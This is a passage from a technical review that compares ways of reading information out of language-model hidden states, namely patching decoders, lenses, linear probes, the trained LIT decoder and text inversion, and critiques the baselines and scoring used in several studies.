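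Contamination can also be partial. The layer 10 output for "James Bond" describes a variable that stands for the number of a film in the James Bond series. The outputs for "Queen Victoria" show no contamination at any of the ten layers, and neither do the published examples from Pythia 12B. Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave open why some models are more prone to contamination and whether another placeholder would help.

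The fall in RougeL after layer 5 is hard to interpret because the experiment always used the same layer as source and target, so a later source layer also meant more contamination. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that contamination may have caused the fall, and the Paris Hilton example supports this explanation. The states from layer 10 may represent the entity just as well as those from layer 5. Patching the states from all source layers into one early layer, as SelfIE does with layer 3, would test this.

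The experiment did not include a lens or a probe for comparison. Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that lenses describe the coming output and fail in early layers, and that a probe would need a class for every possible entity, including ones like the Great Depression that nobody would think to add for "Alexander the Great". These are good reasons to want free text, but they aren't measurements. A limited comparison was possible, for instance by checking whether a lens ranks any word of the Wikipedia description near the top. The experiment shows that patching decoders can describe entities, but not how much better they do so than the alternatives.

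### Words split into several tokens

A tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness". In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) asked whether the state at the last piece comes to represent the whole word. They used a lens and a patching decoder, mainly on Llama 2 7B with Wikipedia text.

They applied the lens to words that do have a token of their own. They split each one artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave the model the pieces after 100 tokens of context. They then looked for the vocabulary entry closest to the state at the last piece. Because they were looking for the current word and not the next one, they replaced the unembedding matrix with the input embedding matrix $E$:

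$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{v}\; E_v \cdot h^{\ell}$$

A word that the tokenizer always splits has no row in $E$, so this lens can never return it. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues used the target prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and patched the state over "X" at the input layer, early enough to leave no trace of the placeholder. They counted an attempt as successful if the model generated all the tokens of the original word.

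| Words | Readout | Success at the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a token of their own, split artificially | Lens on input embeddings | Over 80% (around layer 15) | 93.2% |
| With a token of their own, split by a typo | Lens on input embeddings | About 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Without a token of their own | Patching decoder | 64% (layers 5 to 7) | 77.4% |

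The lens has the highest rates in the table, but this doesn't show that it is the better readout. Words with their own token are more common and appeared whole many times in the model's training data. The lens also has to pick only one entry from a fixed list, while the patching decoder has to produce several tokens without a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues don't report results for the patching decoder on the artificially split words, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

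The difference in layers has the same ambiguity. The patching decoder does best about eight to ten layers before the lens. This may be because the model assembles these words sooner, or because of the readouts themselves, since patching also worked at earlier layers than the lens in the next-token experiments.

The success rates in low layers are evidence against the model mainly guessing the word from its last piece, even though a piece like "appiness" leaves few options. In those layers the state represents little besides the last piece, but success doesn't rise steeply until around layers 3 and 4.

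Kaplan and colleagues also used the decoded states to add words to the model's vocabulary. For each multi-token word, they took the state from the earliest layer at which patching succeeded and converted it into a new entry, using linear maps and a short training run for the new entries with the model's own weights frozen. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2 7B predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly with the enlarged vocabulary and 52.2% with the original. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when they instead built the entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's tokens. The model could therefore use the decoded states as words, which is stronger evidence than a correct repetition.

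The patching decoder did not recover the remaining 22.6% of multi-token words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no whole-word representation for them, but the result would be the same if the decoder had failed to read a representation that was there. They also trained a classifier, which provides a partial check. It assigns a state to the majority class among its four nearest neighbours in the training data, so it isn't a linear probe. At layer 13, it distinguished real multi-token words from shuffled ones with 89% accuracy. The real words it missed were often rare, which fits their suggestion. The classifier outputs only a yes or no, whereas the patching decoder outputs the word.

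In later work, *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the assembly of English words in Llama 2 7B to layer 1, earlier than either readout places it. They used patching to find which components matter, not to generate text. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last piece's own embedding. They also built a probe that predicts from early-layer states whether the assembly has succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97. (AUROC is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.) If they are right, the layer at which a word first becomes readable is only an upper limit on when the model assembles it.

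### The intermediate entity in two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model may first work out that the performer is John Lennon. His name appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so only the hidden states could reveal this step. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used a patching decoder to look for this intermediate entity.

Their target prompt was a version of the description prompt in which every description repeats the name, as in "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". They took the state at the last token of "Imagine" from every source layer, patched it into every target layer and sampled three outputs for each pair of layers. They counted a success if at least one output was about John Lennon. They tested questions that the model had answered correctly, and others where it could give both facts separately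 but failed to combine them. They removed questions that the model could answer when "Imagine" or "the performer of" was left out.

| Model (layers) | Found, correct answers | Mean first layer | Found, wrong answers | Mean first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 41% | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 48% | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 57% | 29.2 |
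| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 78% | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 61% | 6.3 |

The scoring is generous because a 32-layer model gets about 3,000 attempts per question (32 source layers, 32 target layers and three samples), and a single lucky output in a low layer lowers the mean first layer. There is also no control with the same word in a neutral sentence. A model describing the song *Imagine* may well mention John Lennon whether or not anyone has asked about the performer.

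The last token of the whole prompt can be used to check the method, because the correct answers there are known. When the model answered correctly, for example with "Yoko Ono", the decoder found the answer in 71% to 86% of cases. It missed the rest even with thousands of attempts, which Biran and colleagues attribute to approximations in the decoding. When the model answered wrongly, the decoder still found the right answer in 33% to 65% of cases. The model may have represented the answer and then lost it, or the second run may have computed it from a state that represented only "spouse" and "John Lennon".

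Another of their experiments makes this second possibility more likely. They took a later-layer state from a question the model had answered wrongly and patched it into an earlier layer of the same prompt, so that it went through some layers twice. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers when the best layers were chosen in hindsight. Extra layers can evidently complete a step that the model had left unfinished, and a patching decoder adds extra layers whenever it patches a state into a lower layer than the one it came from. The same caution applies when the decoder produces "John Lennon".

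Biran and colleagues prefer patching to lenses and probes partly because, they argue, if the model's own layers can extract a fact from a state, the model can probably also extract it while answering the question. They compare the methods by mapping the layers where decoding succeeded in Llama 2 13B. States from early layers produced John Lennon when patched into the lower part of the second run, while states from later layers did so almost only when patched in at the very end, which is roughly what the logit lens does. The map doesn't show how often each kind of patch succeeds, and they don't report a separate success rate for the logit lens on the intermediate entity.

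They do give lens figures for the final answer, but these come from the separate updates that attention blocks and MLPs write, not from the hidden state. In Llama 2 13B, the predicted token ranked first in the projection of at least one MLP update in 68.5% of correct cases, and this first happened at layer 33 on average. The patching decoder found the answer in 71% of cases, starting at layer 17 on average. In the other five models, the MLP figures were between 18% and 48%, again from later layers than the decoder's. Part of the gap arises because the lens had one attempt per update, while the decoder had three samples for every target layer.

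### Whole documents

In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) tested how much of a document a patching decoder can recover. They included the decoder as a control for a different method, Doc-to-LoRA, in which a trained network reads a document and outputs a small set of changes to a language model's weights. With these changes loaded, the model answers questions as if the document were in its prompt.

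For the control, they averaged Qwen3-4B's hidden states for each scientific abstract at one layer into a single vector and patched this vector into a new prompt. They varied the layer, the number of placeholder slots and the decoding style. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model generated text saying the document was empty. A prompt that began "The following is a scientific abstract" for the model to continue worked better. The best setting was layer 15 with eight slots.

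They then tried to match each of 500 outputs to its source among 100 abstracts from the same subfield.

| Measure | Patching decoder | Doc-to-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Source ranked first (chance: 1%) | 6.0% | 91.8% |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the source | 0.132 | 0.946 |
| Gain in similarity to the source over an unpatched run | 0.211 | 0.794 |
| Outputs that collapsed into repetition | 100 of 500 | 1 of 500 |

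The 6.0% corresponds to 30 correct matches, where guessing would give about 5, although Mansuri and colleagues call it near chance. Random ordering would also give a mean reciprocal rank of only about 0.05. The patching decoder recovers some information about the document, but too little to tell it from others on similar subjects. It was better at naming a whole field from the average of many papers than at matching single documents. Even so, across 28 groups of physics papers, its label was closer to the official name than Doc-to-LoRA's in 5 cases, further away in 15 and tied in 8.

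The two methods started with different amounts of information. The averaged state in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 entries, while Doc-to-LoRA represents each document with 147,456 numbers and has a network trained for the purpose. Averaging also discards the order of the words and produces a vector unlike any that the model forms at a single token. The results show how little one averaged vector yields, and Mansuri and colleagues say that other ways of decoding hidden states might do better. Two candidates are patching in a separate state for each token and using a trained decoder. The researchers couldn't get LatentQA, a decoder of the second kind, to work from its released code, so they report no figure for it.

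## Extracting an entity's attributes: patching against logistic regression

Patching decoders are hard to compare with probes on free-text descriptions, because these have no fixed set of labels. Asking for one attribute at a time solves this problem. For example, a patching decoder can generate the name of the largest city in the United States, and a classifier can pick it from a list. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested both methods on twelve such attributes. Their Patchscope was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of them and significantly less accurate on one. This is probably the best-known evidence that patching can outperform probing, but much of the difference may come from the probe having too few training examples and labels.

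### The facts and the two readouts

The facts come from a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues compiled to study how language models decode relations. Each fact is a triple $(\sigma, \rho, \omega)$ of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, largest city, New York City). The dataset covers 25 factual relations and 8 commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, and includes templates that put each relation into words.

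Ghandeharioun and colleagues used GPT-J. For each triple, they took five passages that mention the subject from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and cut each to a random window of at most 20 tokens to use as a source prompt. Both readouts received the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name and had to produce the object.

The passages were not chosen for the attribute in question, so they often don't mention it. One example in the slides by Ghandeharioun and colleagues reads "included returning Thurman Munson to the team's every", which doesn't say that Munson, a baseball player, was a catcher. A readout can succeed only if the state at "Munson" either represents his position or identifies him well enough for the readout to supply it.

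The comparison used only facts that GPT-J could complete from text, and only relations with at least 15 examples. This left five commonsense and seven factual relations, with 1,453 data points in total.

The Patchscope uses attribute prompts such as "The largest city in x". For Munson the prompt was "In their sport, the position played by x", and GPT-J continued with "the Yankees' catcher, was the most important position on the field", which is clumsy but contains the right answer. The model generated up to 20 tokens for every combination of source and target layer, and a state counted as correctly decoded if the right answer appeared for at least one target layer. This rule is lenient because it gives the Patchscope many attempts.

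The probe is a separate logistic regression for each relation and source layer, with the objects in its training data as labels. It is correct if it gives the highest probability to the right object. The evaluation uses three-fold cross-validation because six of the twelve relations had fewer than 40 data points. The examples are split into three parts, and each part serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the other two.

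### Results by relation

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all source layers, ± the standard deviation across layers. The relations where the Patchscope leads by the most come first.

| Relation | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from country | 5.1 ± 3.7 | 63.8 ± 11.3 | Patchscope |
| Company CEO | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 47.8 ± 13.9 | Patchscope |
| Task done by tool | 10.1 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 13.2 | Patchscope |
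| Fruit outside colour | 35.5 ± 3.1 | 71.0 ± 13.3 | Patchscope |
| Country currency | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 51.0 ± 8.9 | Patchscope |
| Substance phase | 73.8 ± 3.7 | 91.9 ± 1.7 | Patchscope |
| Product by company | 58.9 ± 7.2 | 63.2 ± 10.7 | Neither |
| Star constellation | 17.5 ± 5.3 | 18.4 ± 5.1 | Neither |
| Fruit inside colour | 37.4 ± 6.6 | 38.0 ± 18.7 | Neither |
| Position in sport | 75.9 ± 9.1 | 72.2 ± 7.2 | Neither |
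| Professional sport | 53.8 ± 10.3 | 46.3 ± 14.2 | Neither |
| Object superclass | 65.6 ± 10.5 | 54.8 ± 11.3 | Probe |

The Patchscope's accuracy averages 55.5% over the twelve relations, compared with 38.0% for the probe. Four relations (food, CEO, tool and currency) account for 82% of this difference. The probe gets less than a fifth of the answers right on each of them, while the Patchscope gets about half or more.

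On the five relations where the probe is right more than half the time, the Patchscope averages 65.7% and the probe 65.6%. Selecting relations by the probe's score favours the probe somewhat, but the near tie still suggests that the Patchscope's lead depends less on how well it reads hidden states in general than on whatever makes the probe do so badly on certain relations.

The count of six wins also gives small and large relations the same weight. Six of the relations have at most 39 data points each, or at most 234 of the 1,453 in total, so the other six must average at least 203 each. A win on a relation with 30 examples counts as much as a tie on one with several hundred, although the tie is based on far more evidence.

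### How the gap changes with the source layer

The averages combine layers with very different results. In early layers, the Patchscope does better than the probe on every relation. In middle layers, it does better or about as well. It does worse almost exclusively in later layers.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret patching's lead in the early layers as a sign that linear functions often can't decode the information there, whereas the model's own nonlinear layers can. They again acknowledge that the state need only contain enough information for the later layers to compute the attribute.

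For the first few layers, this may be very little. Before the first layer, the vector for a single-token subject such as "France" is its row in the embedding matrix, so patching it over "x" at the input would be the same as typing "The largest city in France". After one or two layers the vector is still similar to the embedding, so patching it into a low layer should work almost as well. The experiment also includes only facts that GPT-J can complete from text, so the second run can produce the answer once the subject has been identified.

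A linear probe on the same vector must map the embedding of a country's name to a city with a single matrix, and it can learn geography only from its training examples. The Patchscope would therefore have a large lead in early layers even if the state encoded only the country's identity. Success in early layers is more informative for names of several tokens, because attention must first combine the tokens, but it is evidence of when the model recognises the entity rather than when it retrieves the attribute. If recognising the entity is enough to produce the attribute, a model given only the source text should also be able to answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this on the same relations.

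The result reverses in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to late states shifting towards predicting the next token. In the passage about Munson, the token after his name is "to", and his position on the field doesn't help to predict it. They point to a matching result by Hernandez and colleagues, whose linear maps for decoding relations stayed accurate in late layers only when the next token was also the object of the relation.

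This leaves open whether the attribute disappears from late states or just becomes harder for the Patchscope to access. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect the latter. The probe's results give this some support, since a probe that outperforms the Patchscope on the same late states may be reading information the Patchscope misses. According to their slides, the Patchscope does worse than the probe where the probe has few classes to choose from and the relation is easier and more linearly separable.

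With few classes, a probe can also score well without using any information from the model's activations. If 70% of the substances in a dataset were solids, a probe that always answered "solid" would score 70% at every layer. The probe's accuracy on substance phase varies little across layers, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. This could be because it mostly predicts the most common label, or because it decodes the phase equally well at every layer. The accuracy of always guessing the most common label would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include that baseline.

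The late decline may also be partly an effect of patching itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mapped the success rate for every pair of source and target layers and found it highest when both were in the early to middle part of the network. Late target layers did worse, which they attribute to placeholder contamination, since the answer can come anywhere in the next 20 tokens. A state from a late source layer therefore has no good target layer. With a late target, the placeholder interferes and few layers remain to compute the answer, while with an early target, the layers above the patch receive a vector in a form that they normally receive only near the top of the network. A learned map $f$ that translates late states into the form of earlier ones might help, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest a more expressive $f$ as future work.

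The results table gives every source layer equal weight, so the late decline lowers the Patchscope's averages and raises their standard deviations. On the inside colour of fruit, for example, the standard deviation is 18.7 points, compared with 6.6 for the probe. A researcher who could choose the source layer would probably see a larger lead for the Patchscope than the table shows.

### Objects missing from the probe's training data

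In an appendix, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report seven more relations, on which the probe scored exactly 0 at every layer.

| Relation | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Country largest city | 0 | 67.8 |
| Task done by person | 0 | 63.0 |
| Country capital city | 0 | 61.6 |
| Superhero archnemesis | 0 | 41.7 |
| Superhero person | 0 | 28.3 |
| Person father | 0 | 25.3 |
| Work location | 0 | 13.6 |

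Including these relations would give the Patchscope 13 significant wins out of 19. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left them out of the main comparison and attributed the probe's complete failure on them to insufficient training data. Leaving them out was fair, but more data wouldn't have helped the probe on some of them.

In some relations, such as a country's capital, every subject has its own object. If the dataset has 20 countries, cross-validation splits them into parts of 7, 7 and 6.

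1. In the first round, the probe trains on 13 countries. Its labels are their 13 capitals, so the matrix $W_{\mathrm{probe}}$ has 13 rows.
2. The test part contains the other seven countries, including, say, Kenya. Since Nairobi is the capital of no other country, it isn't among the 13 labels.
3. The softmax divides all the probability among the 13 capitals that the probe knows. Nairobi gets none, whatever the hidden state contains.
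4. The same happens to the other six test countries, and again in the second and third rounds. The final score is 0 out of 20.

With 190 countries, the probe would have about 127 labels, but none would be the capital of a test country. Its score would still be 0 at every layer, even if each hidden state encoded the capital's name in a perfectly linear form.

When some subjects share an object, the split limits the probe's score less severely. Suppose $m_c$ of the $n$ examples have object $c$. If the split is random, the other $m_c - 1$ examples all end up in the same part as a given test example with a probability of about $(1/3)^{m_c-1}$, and in that case the probe has no label for it. The highest accuracy that even a perfect probe can expect is therefore about

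$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_c m_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{3^{\,m_c - 1}}\right)$$

An object that occurs once contributes nothing. The limit is 67% for objects that occur twice, 89% for three times and 99% for five times. In a made-up set of 20 countries where eight use the euro, two use the US dollar and ten each have their own currency, the limit for the whole relation is about 47%. A real probe would do worse, since it usually needs more than one example of a label to recognise it.

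This limit matters for the most striking rows of the main results. Two companies seldom have the same CEO, so the limit for the company-CEO relation should be close to zero, and the probe's 5.0% may be about as high as it could get. If so, the 43-point gap is almost no evidence of how well either method reads a hidden state. Missing labels probably also explain part of the gap for currencies, foods and tools. The size of that part depends on how often each object occurs, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't report.

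Missing labels can't explain all of the Patchscope's lead. It leads by 18 points on substance phase and by 36 on the outside colour of fruit, although most substances are solids, liquids or gases and fruit comes in a limited range of colours. These two rows are better evidence for patching than the CEO row, but lenient scoring may also help the Patchscope most where the possible answers are common words.

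A lack of examples may still have limited the probe's accuracy on such relations. If a relation has 39 data points, each round of cross-validation leaves 26 for training. A linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of 26 points, even a random one, in the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's hidden states, so a perfect fit to the training data doesn't show that the probe has found the attribute. It also isn't clear whether the data points are triples or passages. If they are passages, 39 of them would cover only about eight subjects.

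The Patchscope needs no training data of its own, but it can draw on what GPT-J learned from about 402 billion tokens, while the probe has only a few dozen examples.

### What a better linear baseline would need

One possible fix for the probe is to put passages about the same country in both the training and the test data, so that it has a label for every capital. The zeros suggest that Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not split the data this way, since a probe trained on France with the label "Paris" should have got at least a few answers right.

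But with this split, the probe would only have to recognise the country if each country has its own capital. If the capitals were shuffled, so that France always had the label "Nairobi" and Kenya the label "Paris", the probe could learn the new labels just as easily. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task would therefore be near zero. For one-to-one relations, then, a classifier either can't output the answer or can succeed without reading the attribute.

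A linear method that avoids fixed labels already existed. Hernandez and colleagues had introduced an attribute lens, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe as a lens with a map $f$ built on the assumption that the relation is linear. In simplified form, with a matrix $A_\rho$ and a constant $b_\rho$ for each relation, it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U(A_\rho h^{\ell} + b_\rho)\big)$$

The attribute lens passes its result through the model's own output head, so it can produce "Nairobi" (or its first token) even if Nairobi never occurred among the examples used to estimate the map. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call it effective in their overview of earlier methods for extracting features, but their experiment compares the Patchscope only with logistic regression. Running the attribute lens on the same facts would have shown how much of the Patchscope's lead remains when both methods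 have an open vocabulary.

A small nonlinear classifier trained on the same labels as the probe would also have been a useful comparison. Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that patching can capture more complex relations because it uses the model's nonlinear layers, but those layers also contain facts about the world. The classifier would have the advantage of nonlinearity without the advantage of those facts.

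Patching still has a practical advantage when a researcher has no list of candidate answers, because its output is free-form. But the rows with the largest gaps provide little evidence on the separate question of whether patching extracts more information from a hidden state than a linear map can.

### The LatentQA comparison

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, took up six of the seven factual relations to test their trained decoder, LIT. Their model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and the decoder started as a copy of it. They used OpenAI's o1-preview to generate 16,732 training examples:

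- 8,703 in which the prompt contains information that the decoder has to extract
- 4,670 in which the model has to pursue a goal
- 3,359 in which it plays a persona

In some of the training, the decoder did not receive the instruction's hidden states, so that it had to infer the instruction's content from the states of later tokens rather than copy its words. None of the six relations appeared in the training questions.

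In the test, LIT received the hidden states of a phrase containing the subject, such as "the World Cup winner Italy", and a question such as "What is the currency of the country?". For the Patchscope, the phrase's hidden states were inserted into an unfinished sentence, "The official currency of", which the model continued with no extra training. Both could generate up to 20 tokens, and the accuracies are averages over the first 15 layers.

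They copied the probe results from the earlier experiment instead of training a probe, so those results come from GPT-J, a different range of layers and a classifier with the problems described above. The caption of their table describes every entry as a result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a 99% confidence interval, but the ± values for the probe are the earlier standard deviations across GPT-J's layers.

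The following table puts their results next to the original ones, in per cent.

| Readout | Model | Currency | Food | Position | Sport | Product | Constellation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | GPT-J | 17.7 | 5.1 | 75.9 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 17.5 | 38.2 |
| Patchscope, original | GPT-J | 51.0 | 63.8 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 63.2 | 18.4 | 52.5 |
| Patchscope, rerun | Llama 3 8B | 24.3 | 36.2 | 51.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 24.6 | 32.2 |
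| LIT | Llama 3 8B | 86.9 | 68.9 | 65.2 | 90.4 | 71.5 | 39.2 | 70.4 |

Pan and colleagues report that LIT beat the Patchscope by an average of 38.2 points and the probe by 32.2, which agrees with the figures in the table. The lead over the Patchscope is more meaningful because both ran on the same model and the same layers. LIT did better on all six relations, by 14 to 63 points.

Their explanation is that hidden states differ from the input embeddings a model normally receives, which makes untrained methods brittle, and that training teaches the decoder to handle the difference. LIT learned to read layer-15 states that enter at the bottom of the decoder, so all of its layers can process them. Training may also have taught it to answer questions directly. An untrained model that continues "The official currency of" might write about something else for 20 tokens even if it has recognised the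 country. The accuracies alone don't separate these two effects.

These results also don't show that LIT reads the attribute from the hidden state. Pan and colleagues conclude that the decoder draws on its "language prior" to answer new questions. It only needs to recognise LeBron James's name in the hidden states to answer which sport he plays.

The lead over the probe is much weaker evidence. Pan and colleagues take it to suggest that a language model is better than a linear probe at answering questions about hidden states. But GPT-J is a smaller and older model, and on a relation like currency the probe had no label for many of the correct answers. The probe scores higher than LIT on only one relation, position in sport, where many players share each answer and missing labels should matter little.

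On the same six relations, the rerun Patchscope averaged 20 points lower on Llama 3 than the original did on GPT-J. The drop is surprising because Llama 3 is the stronger model and the first 15 layers include the range in which patching had worked best. The rerun Patchscope scores below the copied probe figures on three of the six relations and on average, whereas the original scored above them on average. The two setups differ in the model, the layers and the number of hidden states patched in, and possibly in scoring, so it's hard to say what caused the drop. At the least, the size of the Patchscope's lead over a probe depends on the setup.

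Pan and colleagues also tested their decoder, LIT, against SelfIE on a task where they argue a probe is not applicable. A hidden instruction told the model to play one of 25 famous people or characters, and the decoder had to identify the persona from the hidden states of the user's message. LIT beat SelfIE by 76 points on a varied list of personas and by 77.3 on a harder list of scientists only. None of the test personas appeared in LIT's training data.

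The LIT paper rules out the probe because it requires the personas in advance. But the evaluation also relies on a known set, since GPT-4 matches each free-text answer to a persona, apparently from the same list of 25. One could generate conversations for each persona and train a 25-label classifier on the hidden states. The classifier would have an advantage over LIT because it would train on the personas in the test, but it would show whether the persona is linearly decodable from those states, and so whether SelfIE failed because the information was missing or because it couldn't put the information into words.

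## Answering the same questions from the text alone

The relation experiments leave open whether a decoder that correctly names Italy's currency found the euro in the hidden state or only Italy. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues try to separate the two possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

The term "privileged information" comes from philosophy, where it refers to knowledge about an agent's state that nobody can observe directly. For a language model, it means information that is available from the hidden states but not from the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone can read the name "Italy" in the text, so it isn't privileged, but something the model itself has added to the name could be.

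### The text-only baseline

The simplest control gives a model the source text and the question together as ordinary text, without any hidden states. Li and colleagues ran this control and checked whether the answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. They compared this text-only baseline with LIT, which received the hidden states of all the tokens, and with a Patchscope, which received one hidden state. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. The model under study (the target model) and the decoder always started from the same model.

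The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the first 15 source layers for LIT and the Patchscope. The Patchscope again counts as correct if any target layer produces the right answer.

| Model | Readout | Currency | Food | Position | Sport | Product | Constellation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Text-only baseline | 82 | 58 | 59 | 76 | 67 | 43 | 64 |
| Llama | LIT | 79 | 45 | 66 | 84 | 67 | 41 | 64 |
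| Llama | Patchscope | 31 | 21 | 41 | 73 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
| Ministral | Text-only baseline | 85 | 45 | 57 | 83 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Ministral | LIT | 77 | 48 | 59 | 78 | 67 | 39 | 61 |
| Ministral | Patchscope | 14 | 1 | 22 | 61 | 47 | 15 | 27 |

The means give the food relation, with 36 examples, the same weight as position in sport, with 1,344. When the relations are weighted by their number of examples, LIT scores 71% on Llama against the baseline's 66%, and 66% on Ministral against the baseline's 69%, so neither has a clear lead. LIT does significantly better on position in sport with both models, but this may only reflect how it answers. LIT learned to answer briefly, while a chat model often writes a long reply and may not reach the answer within 20 tokens.

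LIT and the baseline tie on these six relations, so LIT's high score is not evidence that it reads privileged information from the hidden states. If the baseline had scored far lower, the hidden states would have had to supply something that the text lacked. But the tie doesn't show that LIT reads only the subject's name either, because a decoder that found the currency itself in the hidden state would score about the same.

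The baseline runs the same model on the same text, so it computes much the same hidden states before answering. The control shows only that one can answer these questions without inspecting those states.

A decoder can still help with questions the text can't answer, such as at which layer a model recognises a name, or whether a particular state still contains it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) write that if a text-only model matched trained decoders on every task, the decoders would still help to find out what a specific state contains or to audit a different model, but would have no advantage for monitoring a model's behaviour.

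The Patchscope's deficit of 26 points on Llama is harder to interpret, because its score changed considerably when Li and colleagues reran the experiment. They first ran the combinations of inputs and layers in parallel on separate GPUs. When they ran them one after another, the average rose from 38% to 49%, and the score for sport reached 86%, higher than both LIT and the text-only baseline. They attribute the change to non-determinism. However, all six scores rose, by 6 to 14 points, which random variation would seldom produce. An unidentified difference between the two runs seems more likely. Pan and colleagues had measured 32% on nearly the same model, so roughly the same experiment has now produced three quite different figures.

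### Text inversion

The text-only baseline has the words of the source text, but LIT receives only vectors. If LIT is to answer in the same way as the baseline, the vectors must preserve enough of the text. Li and colleagues tested this with text inversion, which means reconstructing the input from the hidden states and answering from the reconstruction:

1. They ran 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, through the target model and took the hidden states after layer 15.
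2. They trained a second model to output each passage from its hidden states. One version received the states of all the tokens, and another only the state of the last token.
3. They applied this reconstruction model to the texts from the six relations, which it had not seen in training.
4. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to a language model that had no access to the hidden states.

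They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with the original on a scale from 0 to 100. Given all the states, Llama reconstructed its own inputs almost word for word, scoring 95.5. Given a single state, it scored only 6.5. T5-Base, a much smaller model from Google, scored 13.3 from a single Llama state.

At such low scores, the outputs in the examples keep the structure of the original text but usually not the names. For "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", T5 produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". For a text about the sister of Percy and Eric Snow, it produced one about the sister of Michael and Joe Swan.

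The next table compares answers from the reconstructed text with those from the verbal decoders on Llama. The figures are percentages averaged over the six relations.

| Hidden states available | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | LIT, average of layers 1 to 15 | 64 |
| All tokens | LIT, layer 15 only | 61 |
| All tokens, layer 15 | Reconstruction, then a chat model | 64 |
| One token | Patchscope, average of layers 1 to 15, any target layer | 38 |
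| One token | Patchscope, layer 15 into the bottom of the decoder | 10 |
| One token, layer 15 | Reconstruction by T5, then a chat model | 31 |
| One token, layer 15 | Reconstruction by Llama, then a chat model | 26 |

The reconstruction from all the states is so accurate that the chat model does as well with it as with the original text. This completes the argument from the first control by showing that the states contain the input text, which is enough to answer these questions. When both methods use only layer 15, LIT beats inversion on position (68% to 58%) and on sport (83% to 76%), although Li and colleagues claim that inversion always beats the decoders. LIT may lead on these questions because its answers are shorter.

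In the single-state results, reconstruction by T5 beats the full Patchscope on currency, food and product but falls at least 20 points behind on the other three relations. The Patchscope gets 32 attempts per state, one for each target layer, while the reconstruction gets one. With a single attempt, the Patchscope's accuracy drops to 10%.

An imprecise reconstruction is also a weaker control than an exact one, because a correct answer from it doesn't prove that the input text alone was enough. Pizza Hut Park and the Emirates Stadium are both football grounds, so the wrong text could still give the right answer to a question about the sport. The words "Pizza Hut Park" don't mention football, so the target model may have added that information. Li and colleagues think reconstructions are unlikely to contain such additions, since training rewards exact copies. But when the reconstructing model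 can't copy the text, its best option is to guess something similar, and the guess may reflect what the target model knows about the original.

Inversion also shows only that a decoder could work by recovering the text, but some of LIT's outputs suggest that it sometimes does. Given the states of "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and asked for the official currency, LIT answered "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", which repeats the source text. When the question used "monetary unit" instead, it correctly answered the New Zealand dollar. When the question included a false assertion about the currency, LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel", so the wording of the question can override what the decoder gets from the states.

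The problem also affects decoders with broader training. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, text inversion explains many apparent successes of the public Activation Oracles, because they were trained mostly to predict tokens near a hidden state. An oracle can therefore answer by paraphrasing the nearby text. It is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

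A plain text-only baseline may be too weak to detect this, because it lacks the oracle's training. In one test, an oracle had to explain why the model Qwen3-8B was about to revise a line of reasoning. Bauer and colleagues report that it scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last hidden state alone and 2.10 from the last 50. The higher score was better than Qwen3-8B's own score from the full text, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the hidden states from that of the training. A stronger control would train a model on the same questions and answers as the oracle, but give it the preceding text instead of the hidden states. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and found similar performance, but they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence.

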